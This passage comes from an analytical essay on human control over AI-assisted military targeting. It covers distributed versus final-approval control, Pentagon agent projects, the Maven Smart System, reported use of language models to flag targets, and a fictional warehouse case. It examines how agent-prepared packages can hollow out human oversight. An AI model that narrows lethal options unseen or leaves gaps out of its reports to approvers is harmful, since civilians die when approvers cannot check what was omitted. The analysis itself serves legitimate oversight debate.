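Assigning responsibility is also a serious difficulty for distributed control, as Ekelhof partly concedes, because in a process with forty participants, each has a partial excuse. If a single informed person gives final approval, investigators can start with that person. Article 36 makes the same point but adds that the fault may lie elsewhere, for instance with whoever supplied wrong information.

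The third job is to be a "moral agency enactor", meaning that a being capable of moral choice decides whether people live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that respect for an enemy's humanity requires a human intention behind the killing. Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing an autonomous weapon to a lion, whose hunting shows no disrespect for its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Burri reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because the objection to autonomous weapons would apply equally to one that never made a mistake.

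Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote about weapons, so the three jobs they give the human need some adjustment for an approver who receives a folder from an agent. The approver has to catch errors in the folder, such as a misidentified building, rather than weapon malfunctions. To be accountable, the approver must know enough that ignorance is not an excuse. The moral job takes more than a human's approval, because someone who approves every recommendation without reading it has hardly made a choice.

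For that reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think presence alone is enough. They also want training against automation bias and systems that present their data in terms people can grasp and give reasons for each recommendation. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), they admitted that deep neural networks mostly could not meet the second requirement, and concluded that weapons that failed it were incompatible with meaningful human control.

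### What goes wrong after the planning stops

Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch "wider loop" overly permissive. They accept that control at the planning stage has some value in deliberate targeting, where the staff know the target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. It helps much less with dynamic targeting, because planners cannot assess a missile launcher that nobody has found yet, or the street where it will be standing when a weapon strikes it.

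They also object that the wider loop leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch. The newer version of the Harpy can search an area for up to nine hours. Suppose its operators launch it over empty country and, six hours later, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a school. The decision to launch may have been sound, but nobody can now revise it. The state still owes the children a duty of care but has given up its means of acting on it. In a 2019 statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, the ICRC similarly objected that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture the human control that the law requires.

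The Dutch position is more careful than this criticism suggests. Under the conditions that the 2015 advisers and Roorda set for a launch, a careful commander would not send a Harpy for nine hours over a district with schools in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that limits set before launch are enough only if they are so tight that each choice of target traces back to a person. A salvo of missiles that divides up a specific line of tanks meets this standard, but a missile that searches a mapped area for any target probably does not. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how large an area a weapon may search.

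The history of Brimstone, a British missile, gives some support to both views. An early version could only search for its own targets, and it did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even the users of such weapons have doubts about them. An advocate of distributed control could point out that the rules of engagement, which commanders and governments settle long before any attack, kept the early version out of use.

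Amoroso and Tamburrini do not want a person to approve every shot. They think that a ban on all autonomy would be too strict, because it would catch systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets faster than people can consider each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, set out five levels of control, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
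- L2: a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

L1 and L2 would be the rule for all weapons, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. Deliberate targeting could go ahead at L3 because people have already chosen the target during planning, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful. L4 could be acceptable for purely defensive systems. L5 is incompatible with meaningful human control, except within the very tight limits already described.

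### Information that arrives late

That last confirmation is the part of the demanding version that planning cannot replace. However careful planners are on Monday, they cannot know that the brigade's staff will have left the compound by Wednesday. Article 36 observes that information about the setting of an attack becomes less accurate and relevant over time. Armed forces accept this too. The US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (August 2023), advises staff to revisit vetting and validation when new intelligence arrives or the situation changes.

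People who decide late can use fresh information only if someone supplies it. On 28 February 2026, a US strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed scores of children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), relying on reporting by the *New York Times*, says a preliminary US military finding attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's own target-development software, to recheck the old data, for the sake of "expediency". In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported that it had not been confirmed whether AI played a part.

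If those accounts are right, the Minab strike shows why old information needs a late check. It also suggests that the check depends on people well before final approval, since someone had to act on the warnings and get new imagery to the approver. Advocates of distributed control can therefore accept the argument from fresh information and still say it supports a late check by the whole team, including the analysts and the surveillance crew. But a person who decides with the latest facts often has the least time to think about them.

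### The commander's last word

American officials have relied heavily on the minimal version during the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop also quotes him as saying that people will always make "final decisions on what to shoot". NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal decisions.

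A reasonable case supports these statements. Commanders have always relied on analysts, maps and instruments for the work in the target folder. An approver can prevent the strike by refusing, whether people or software prepared the folder, so the machine cannot attack anyone by itself. The commander is also answerable for approving a strike. The software may also improve the decision. Joseph Votel, who led the same command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left large amounts of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it.

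Defenders of this view also cite doctrine. According to *FM 3-60*, commanders are "the final approval authority on targeting activities and acceptable levels of risk" and can delegate or withhold that authority. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, quotes the principle in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He argues that humans remain in the loop because targeting is a command process, in which machines may help detect targets but never take on a commander's responsibility.

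The manual gives less support to control at final approval than this use of it implies, because "final" there means that the commander has the deciding say. That authority covers all of targeting, including the list of priority targets, the standards for selecting them and the plan for collecting intelligence, but the manual does not require control to sit in the last decision before an attack. The US Army also describes targeting as a command function that needs many disciplines, and requires validation before anyone can approve an engagement. In Fecteau's own account of a strike, analysts verify the intelligence and lawyers review it before the commander decides, which is closer to distributed control than to the minimal version.

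The manual also predates the current use of AI. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows more use of AI in designating targets.

### Supporting the kill chain or controlling it

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who was the principal attack planner of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, offers a more careful version of the official position. He told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the military's name for the process of identifying and striking a target. He said that US forces have long automated parts of targeting, and that the standard is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

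The distinction is clear at the extremes. A program that sorts radar images supports the chain, and a program that selects and strikes a target with nobody watching controls it. An agent that picks the compound out of forty candidates, writes the folder and recommends a bomb is harder to classify. If control means formal power, the agent supports the chain, because it can neither approve the strike nor release the weapon. But if approvers accept nearly all its recommendations and cannot explain why it picked the compound, the agent largely determines which buildings the aircraft hit. That would at least count as a problem under Deptula's standard of human judgement, but not under Cooper's assurance.

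Fecteau shares this worry, warning that people may still make the final call but "increasingly validate model logic rather than independently challenge it". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies a similar risk that technology may drive human decisions when humans and machines work at different speeds, however tight the guardrails.

Written policies also tend to call for more than a final human decision. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO to appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies how much is appropriate, and the US directive covers the design of weapons, not the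 software that prepares a target folder. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated version of the directive within 90 days, while Senator Mark Kelly was trying to write the 2023 policy into law.

The argument for distributed control is a stronger objection to the minimal version of this view than to the demanding one. "Humans make the final decision" remains true even if machines take over every earlier step, so the statement cannot show whether human control has declined. The approver can refuse a bad strike if the problem is visible in the material presented for approval, but cannot recover a doubt that a human analyst would have raised.

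### Whether the two sides disagree

An advocate of distributed control would reply to the demanding version that the approver's judgement rests largely on other people's work. The approver has not seen the compound and knows it through the folder. In its paper, Article 36 accepts that the information may come from wider human and technological systems, and requires only that it "coalesce" at some point into a basis for an informed judgement. It also wants the people who produce that information to be accountable. Roff and Moyes want human control before, during and after the use of force, and at other levels of command as well as the tactical one. The pilot who bombs through cloud would probably fail their test as an individual, but the mission could pass if the approver on the ground understood the strike.

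The two positions are compatible. Ekelhof holds that the early steps matter to control, and Article 36 holds that an informed decision about each attack is necessary. A government could require both, and Roorda's central decision comes close to doing so because it depends on all the planning before it. The conflict begins when someone treats one part as sufficient. The Dutch advisers did this for autonomous weapons when they accepted a well-informed decision to deploy in place of later supervision. The minimal version treats the last decision as sufficient, which neither Ekelhof nor Article 36 could accept.

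Article 36 itself now also objects to the use of AI earlier in the targeting process. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. They believe such systems have so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, though their short statement gives no figures. If Article 36 wanted only a human decision at the end, it would have no reason to object to a recommendation that a person can reject.

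Requiring both kinds of check doesn't settle how to divide staff and time between them. According to *FM 3-60*, target development may take weeks or months at a joint headquarters but only minutes or hours at a tactical one, and Army units usually lack the staff to do it to the joint standard. When the missile launcher drives out of the compound at night, any extra time the analyst takes leaves less for the approver. Ekelhof's work suggests giving priority to the analyst's time and Article 36's suggests giving it to the approver's, but neither shows which would save more civilians.

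Agents make the combined standard harder to meet. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow a light final check on a planned target because people chose that target during planning. But if an agent selected the compound, assembled the evidence and ranked the compound first, and the staff passed the folder along without examining it, no person has yet chosen the target. The approver would have to make that choice at the end, in whatever time is left.

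## Which targeting steps AI agents now perform

The US military already uses AI to find possible targets, and officials have demonstrated software that ranks the aircraft available to strike them. There is much less public evidence that agents carry a target through several steps by themselves. Most of the AI in public accounts of targeting recognises objects in images or moves information between staff, and software that does only this is not an agent. The clearest official plan to give targeting work to agents is a Pentagon project called Agent Network.

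### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, created Agent Network in January 2026 as one of seven "pace-setting projects" in its new AI strategy. The strategy defines the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026), which is nearly the whole targeting cycle. The department launched Agent Network on 25 June. In the press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

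The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's main AI programmes, leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors include Palantir, a data company, and Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI tools. Perez reports in the trade publication MeriTalk that officials want the agents to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. They plan to start with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where a target will be or what it will do.

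Work on the system began with the launch. CDAO describes a phased approach, starting with a common framework for agents, followed by "initial targeting agents within the first year". The department promised rigorous testing during development and fielding, but the release contains no test results.

Other parts of the Pentagon are building agents too. In *Written Statement for the Record*, CDAO head Cameron Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. His examples were searches of US law and live guidance on the law of armed conflict, not work on particular targets. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence official who does not work on Agent Network says that many offices are starting to use agents and that tracking how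 each one performs is a major challenge.

### What the Pentagon's denial covers

The Department of War says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By this account, no agent releases a weapon, and none orders an attack on a target that no person has chosen.

The release does not rule out an agent that decides which targets the commander can choose from. Suppose an agent examined forty sites and showed the commander only three. The commander would still select the target, so the denial would be true, but the commander would never have considered the other thirty-seven sites. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scale of control, this would be L2. The release is also consistent with L3, where the agent would propose only the brigade's compound and wait for the commander to approve or reject it.

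Officials do not mention vetting, validation, ranking or collateral damage estimates in the release. The agents clearly do at least part of the analysis, because scanning intelligence and picking out what matters is analysts' work. Some ranking or filtering also seems unavoidable, since an agent that scans everything and presents a few options must leave out most of what it finds. The release does not indicate who performs the other steps.

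If agents produce options within seconds, as promised, it matters when people check them. Staff could vet and validate a missile launcher in advance, so that the agent only reports that a known target has appeared. NATO's matrix for time-sensitive targets similarly settles many questions before the target appears. Staff could instead check the option after it reaches the commander, which would take much longer than a few seconds. The Pentagon's description fits both arrangements, and also one in which nobody vets the target before the commander decides.

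### From a detection to a strike in the Maven Smart System

Much more is publicly known about the Maven Smart System, which US forces already use widely. Palantir built the system, which grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to sort drone video that Ekelhof described. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, Palantir's unpublished documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

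Suppose a drone films the launcher as it leaves the compound. The video reaches Maven together with satellite images, intercepted signals and other data. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed data from 179 sources into its version of Maven. An image-recognition model labels the launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. An analyst is responsible for reviewing the label.

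In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects the detection and views nearby aircraft and other means of attack. An algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the user can compare their distance, time to strike and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

In the demonstration, this looks like one person's job. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes an additional step in the version that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where the software supports a strike request that the chain of command must approve. People therefore perform at least four steps: they check the label, choose the target, choose the means of attack and approve the strike. Public accounts do not establish whether the software blocks a strike if someone skips a step, or whether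 one person may perform several.

The analyst who reviews a label confirms only that the object in the box is a launcher. CSIS calls this review "validation", but validation in the targeting cycle is broader. The review is also not full vetting, because a correct label on a building does not show who is working inside it.

During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised the whole targeting sequence, including narrowing candidates to lawful, valid targets and ranking them by priority. Probasco lists these as steps in the exercise but does not say the software performed them. Probasco is clear that the algorithms highlighted images for analysts to look at. Soldiers could choose which algorithms to apply, and switched some off when they noticed accuracy had dropped. The system can also limit what users see according to their role and clearance, so an approver may not see the same information as the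 analyst.

Much of the work Maven has taken over is gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are probably rhetorical, but other officials describe the same change. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports Stanley's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff had to move detections by hand from one of those systems to the next, which took time but involved no judgement about the target. An armed force can automate that step without giving up much control, provided nobody was using the delay to catch mistakes.

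### Language models inside Maven

Maven also gives its users access to language models, and with them the software begins to analyze data as well as gather it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

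The evidence for agents inside Maven comes mainly from Palantir. CSIS reviewed company documents that describe Maven Agent Studio, a tool that gives users "interactive assistants". In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described an agent that received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps, which would be part of target development. But Palantir's example does not show that any headquarters works this way, and an assistant that only answers one question at a time is not an agent, even if the product is called one.

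There is better evidence that a language model has helped to find targets in a real war. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several people familiar with US operations who told CNN that tools such as Anthropic's model Claude sifted data in the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders. These sources are anonymous, and their account leaves unclear whether Claude searched through several steps or answered analysts' individual questions. They also do not say who vetted the potential targets afterwards.

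Claude, the model described in these reports, may no longer be in use. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move away from Anthropic's models was nearly complete. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. The spring reports about Claude may therefore not hold for its successor.

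### Users, staff and speed

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS had earlier estimated roughly 80,000 by projecting forward Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. These totals include everyone from troops in the field to the National Guard Bureau, so they do not show how many people work on targets. New users may not need much training, since the U.S. Army was developing an eight-hour operator course in early 2026.

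The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco, who reported in August 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps's cell had about 20 people, while the one in Iraq had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

The comparison is between two different organisations, not one unit before and after it adopted the software. The Iraq cell was fighting a real war with the technology of its day, while the corps achieved its result in exercises. Probasco relied on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one exercise. She does not define "performance" or say which steps each of the 20 people carried out. The tools she describes are image recognition and digital workflows, so the figure shows little about agents. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published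 her study, repeated the comparison in 2026, citing her work and adding no new measurements.

More recent official figures cover output and speed, not staff. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. In his May testimony he said that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He did not define either measure, so it is unclear from them which steps became faster or whether staff dropped any.

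The Scarlet Dragon ratio also may not apply to a war. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command before Cooper, said his staff had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets a day. Lyngaas adds that the growth in data created a need for more people to review and approve potential targets and to carry out the strikes. If so, automation moved some of the human work to later steps instead of removing it.

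### NATO's version

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and could run on the alliance's classified network. It supports models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the programme, said NATO may now use the system for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". This permission is not evidence that anyone has yet used it to prepare a strike.

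NATO officials intend the Maven Smart System to be used for targeting. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* reports that NATO's operational headquarters expects the platform to support intelligence fusion, targeting and planning. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David says his team is connecting sensors and weapons from several nations into one kill chain. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* cites David's statement that the alliance built and deployed more than 50 applications on the system in 2025.

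None of these statements describes software that vets, validates or ranks a target. In the one test that NATO describes in any detail, the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated parts of the exercise script and the opposing side's responses, which is work for exercise staff rather than targeting staff. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO joint headquarters, told Janes in March that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO's public targeting doctrine, which predates the purchase, still assigns targeting work to people.

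### Who performs each step

There is less public information about AI at the two ends of the planning process. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Scale AI had won a contract under the Thunderforge programme to bring agents into military planning. CSET's 2026 study proposes how AI could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which staff plan each day's air missions. CSET found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets at individual units.

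In the table, "fielded" means officials or reporters describe use in real operations. "Demonstrated" means shown in an exercise or a public demonstration, "announced" means included in an official plan, and "vendor claim" means described only by the seller.

| Step | Who traditionally does it | What public evidence shows software doing | Kind and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and planning the campaign | Joint force commander and planning staff | Agents are to assist with planning; no sign that software sets objectives | Announced; weak |
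| Finding and analysing possible targets | Intelligence analysts | Image recognition labels objects; language models flag candidates | Fielded; strong for image recognition, moderate for language models because Lyngaas relies on anonymous sources |
| Building the target folder | Intelligence analysts | Maven gathers data in one place; agents query detections and suggest next steps | Fielded and strong for gathering data; vendor claim for agents |
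| Vetting | Intelligence staff, with a quality check at a higher command | Maven presents labels for analysts to review; no sign of an agent vetting a target | Fielded for labels; no public evidence for agents |
| Validation | Target Validation Board, with legal advisers | Agents answer general questions about the law of armed conflict; no sign of software validating a target | Official claim by Stanley, with no link to specific targets; very weak |
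| Nominating and ranking targets | Component commands, working groups and the joint force commander | Agents are to present options, which implies some filtering | Announced; weak |
| Choosing the means of attack | Weapons planners | Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets | Demonstrated; moderate |
| Collateral damage estimate | Certified analysts | Older programs calculate estimates; Maven displays information on civilian populations | Fielded for the older programs; no public evidence for agents |
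| Planning the mission | Component planners | AI could speed up the planning of air missions | Proposal by CSET; no evidence of use |
| Final approval | The approver | Maven passes the request to the chain of command | Demonstrated, according to Probasco; officials consistently say that people decide |
| Assessing the strike | Intelligence analysts | Maven shows the effects and stores analysts' assessments | Demonstrated; moderate |

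Public evidence of AI agents' involvement is weakest for vetting, validation, target ranking and collateral damage estimates. Advocates of distributed control place much of their confidence in these checks. AI agents may do some of this work without public documentation. Probasco, for example, deliberately left out details of how Maven operates because US forces were using it.

The Pentagon has since become less open. By late November 2026 it had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned the office's website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the new site no longer gave basic details of the office's priorities and structure, and that spokespersons would not confirm who was in charge of Maven. People outside the military therefore cannot tell whether an analyst or an agent did the vetting for a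 particular strike.

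## The case that a signature at the end is not enough

Suppose an AI agent finds a building, checks the intelligence on it, estimates the damage and recommends a bomb, and an officer then approves the strike. Critics of military AI believe the officer would have little left to decide by then.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The article concludes that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. Потапов (2026) relayed this conclusion for Russian readers in *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ*. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice from the House of Representatives'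 Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, almost certainly describes the same hearing. It lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two smaller institutes. Human Rights Watch had already described how armed forces are quickly bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including the choice of targets and the weighing of civilian harm, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for UN talks.

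The fullest versions of the argument are in two articles on Opinio Juris, a blog about international law. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) examines how decision-support systems change the judgement of the people who use them. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey write that such systems "only nominally preserve human control". Both articles describe how an armed force could lose what Ekelhof calls "distributed control", though neither uses the term.

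### How early choices limit later ones

As Ekelhof warned in 2018, every choice in the targeting cycle limits the options of the people who decide later. If analysts study ninety buildings and put nine forward, and the validation board then drops six, the approver can approve at most three. Rejecting one of those does not bring back a better target that the analysts or the board dropped a week earlier.

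In a human process, somebody made each of those cuts and can explain why. Software can change this without changing anyone's formal powers. Marijan points out in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that by the time a commander authorises a strike, the system's design, its data and the expected pace may already have influenced the commander's judgement. Woodcock and Dorsey call the result a "choice architecture", an arrangement of information and options that steers the person choosing. They blame the speed of the software, the number of targets it produces, and interfaces that present an answer in fluent language while hiding the calculations behind it. In their account, people stay in the process but increasingly approve outputs instead of examining the underlying intelligence.

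### Choices that no person made

The loss is greater when software makes several choices in a row. The illustrated story *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how this could happen. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, made it with the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The events are fictional, but the two organisations say advanced militaries already use the technology.

In the story, an army's software scans satellite images and marks twelve sites with unusual activity, one of them a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust a machine translation, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy at seven out of ten, the score at which it classifies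 a person as a member. Because of the emergency, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Commanders quickly sign off and send a drone. Its software labels crates and men of military age, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows.

Much of the trouble starts with the machine translation, which causes the emergency. The emergency shortens the review, and the shortened review lets through a score based partly on other machine translations, of Christo's social media posts. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that the algorithms are "chained together", each with its own flaws, and feed into one another. Airwars and AI Now chose every failure in the story, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

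Elsewhere Khlaaf argues that the attention to human oversight hides the real fault, the inaccuracy of generative models, which are often right only about half the time. Figures like that go out of date quickly, and a defender of agents could wait for a model that makes fewer mistakes than analysts do.

The argument about inherited choices is stronger because it also applies to accurate software. Any system that classifies people needs a cut-off, and any system that ranks buildings has to weigh a strong source against a recent one. An advocate of distributed control could count the setting of Christo's cut-off at seven as human control, but the person who set it had never heard of Christo and was not judging the evidence against him.

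### The people who could have said no

A human chain includes people who can intervene before the approver is involved. An analyst can object that the evidence is thin. The officer who vets the target can ask for another drone flight. A component command can refuse to nominate the target, in which case no package reaches the approver. These interventions are hard to see from outside because a target dropped before approval never appears in a count of strikes. An armed force that removes these people may therefore not notice that it has lost their checks.

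Woodcock and Dorsey defend the delays that such people cause. They write that friction is "the affordance of space in which verification, doubt, and legal assessment occur".

Armed forces can also lose these people for reasons other than AI. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The Pentagon says the centre has built a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant, which cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey answer that saving time does not by itself make the check more accurate or protect anyone.

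The approver then receives finished packages, often a great many. According to Just Security, a website on law and security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets attacked in 96 hours, 2,000 of which came from Grok, a language model made by xAI. That averages one target every 69 seconds. Many approvers presumably worked at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target.

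Shoker and Dorsey mention reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target in Gaza from a list of 37,000. At that pace, one person could validate the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

Some people who are not campaigners describe the division of labour in much the same way, so the dispute is over what the human can still control. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral quoted in The Innovator, said that a human is still in the loop while AI does work that used to take days of analysis.

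Few individual cases are publicly known that could test this. In 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, who was 20 and a student. Marijan writes that his is the first publicly known death in an airstrike where officials have acknowledged that AI helped with the targeting. That acknowledgement does not show that a human team would have spared him.

### The same warehouse with and without an agent

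In this fictional example, an army believes its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. Lorries come and go at night. An informant has reported rockets there, and two men in an intercepted phone call discuss "the long ones".

In the first version, people do the intermediate work. The officer who vets the intelligence discovers that the informant was one of the men on the phone, so the army has one source, not two. She asks for another drone flight. The video shows long crates in the north bay and men loading flour in the south bay. At validation, the legal adviser reports that a food company rents the southern half, and the board approves an attack on the north bay only, after midnight. The analyst who prepares the collateral damage estimate notices washing on a line behind the office and suspects that a caretaker's family lives there, so he recommends a smaller bomb. By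 the time the package reaches the approver, the target is half a building, and the approver can call the people who narrowed it down.

In the second version, an officer instructs an agent to find rocket stores within thirty kilometres of the front. The agent compares ninety buildings and ranks the warehouse first. It counts the informant and the phone call as two sources, which raises its confidence. It finds no civilian tenant, because the food company's lease is on paper in the town hall. Few phones are active there at night, so the agent treats the building as empty, runs the damage estimate and recommends a large bomb at two in the morning. Twelve minutes after the instruction, the approver opens a four-page package with a confidence score of 91 per cent and an estimate of no civilian casualties.

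The table lists ten questions about the warehouse and marks which ones the approver can answer from the agent's package.

| Check | Question | Who deals with it in the human chain | Can the approver answer it from the agent's package? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Is this the building in the reports? | Vetting officer | Yes: the package has coordinates and images |
| Vetting | How recent is the evidence? | Vetting officer | Yes: every item has a date |
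| Vetting | Are the informant and the phone call separate sources? | Vetting officer | No: the package does not identify the men on the phone |
| Vetting | Could the lorries be carrying something else? | Imagery analyst | Partly: the package has images, but only those the agent picked |
| Validation | Would destroying the rockets serve the commander's objective? | Validation board | Yes: the approver knows the objective |
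| Validation | Does anyone else use the building? | Legal adviser | No: the package gives no tenant and no list of the records searched |
| Validation | Why this building and not one of the other eighty-nine? | Validation board | No: the package leaves out the lower-ranked buildings |
| Damage estimate | How many civilian casualties does the estimate predict? | Damage analyst | Yes: none |
| Damage estimate | Who is inside at night? | Damage analyst | No: the package does not mention that the estimate relies on phone activity |
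| Damage estimate | Would a smaller bomb be enough? | Damage analyst and weapons planner | Partly: the package compares two bombs, but only for the whole building |

The approver can fully answer four of the ten questions, all about things the package contains or the approver already knows. The four pages leave out the double-counted source, the food company, the other buildings and the caretaker's family, and nothing in them indicates that anything is missing. The approver can order another drone flight, as the vetting officer did, but has no particular reason to do so.

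This example favours the critics because the people in it are diligent and the agent reports no doubts. A careless team could also have bombed the family, and a better agent might have listed its assumptions, so the example cannot show which arrangement would kill fewer civilians. Even so, distributed control has ended in the second version, almost by definition, because one officer wrote an instruction, another approved the result, and no person exercised any control in between. Whether the approver's control is enough by itself depends on whether the approver could have found the family before two in the morning.

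Some American lawmakers want to close part of this gap. In July, three members of the House introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the warehouse, such a rule might lead someone to watch the drone video and see the flour. It would do little about the other eighty-nine buildings, because it covers only targets the software has already put forward. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would apply earlier in the process by directing the Pentagon to extend its rules on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

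In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), a group of organisations calls on companies and states to stop providing any AI for the kill chain. The warehouse case alone does not justify that, because an army could also fix the problem by putting the vetting officer back.

### Whether the lost work was control in the first place

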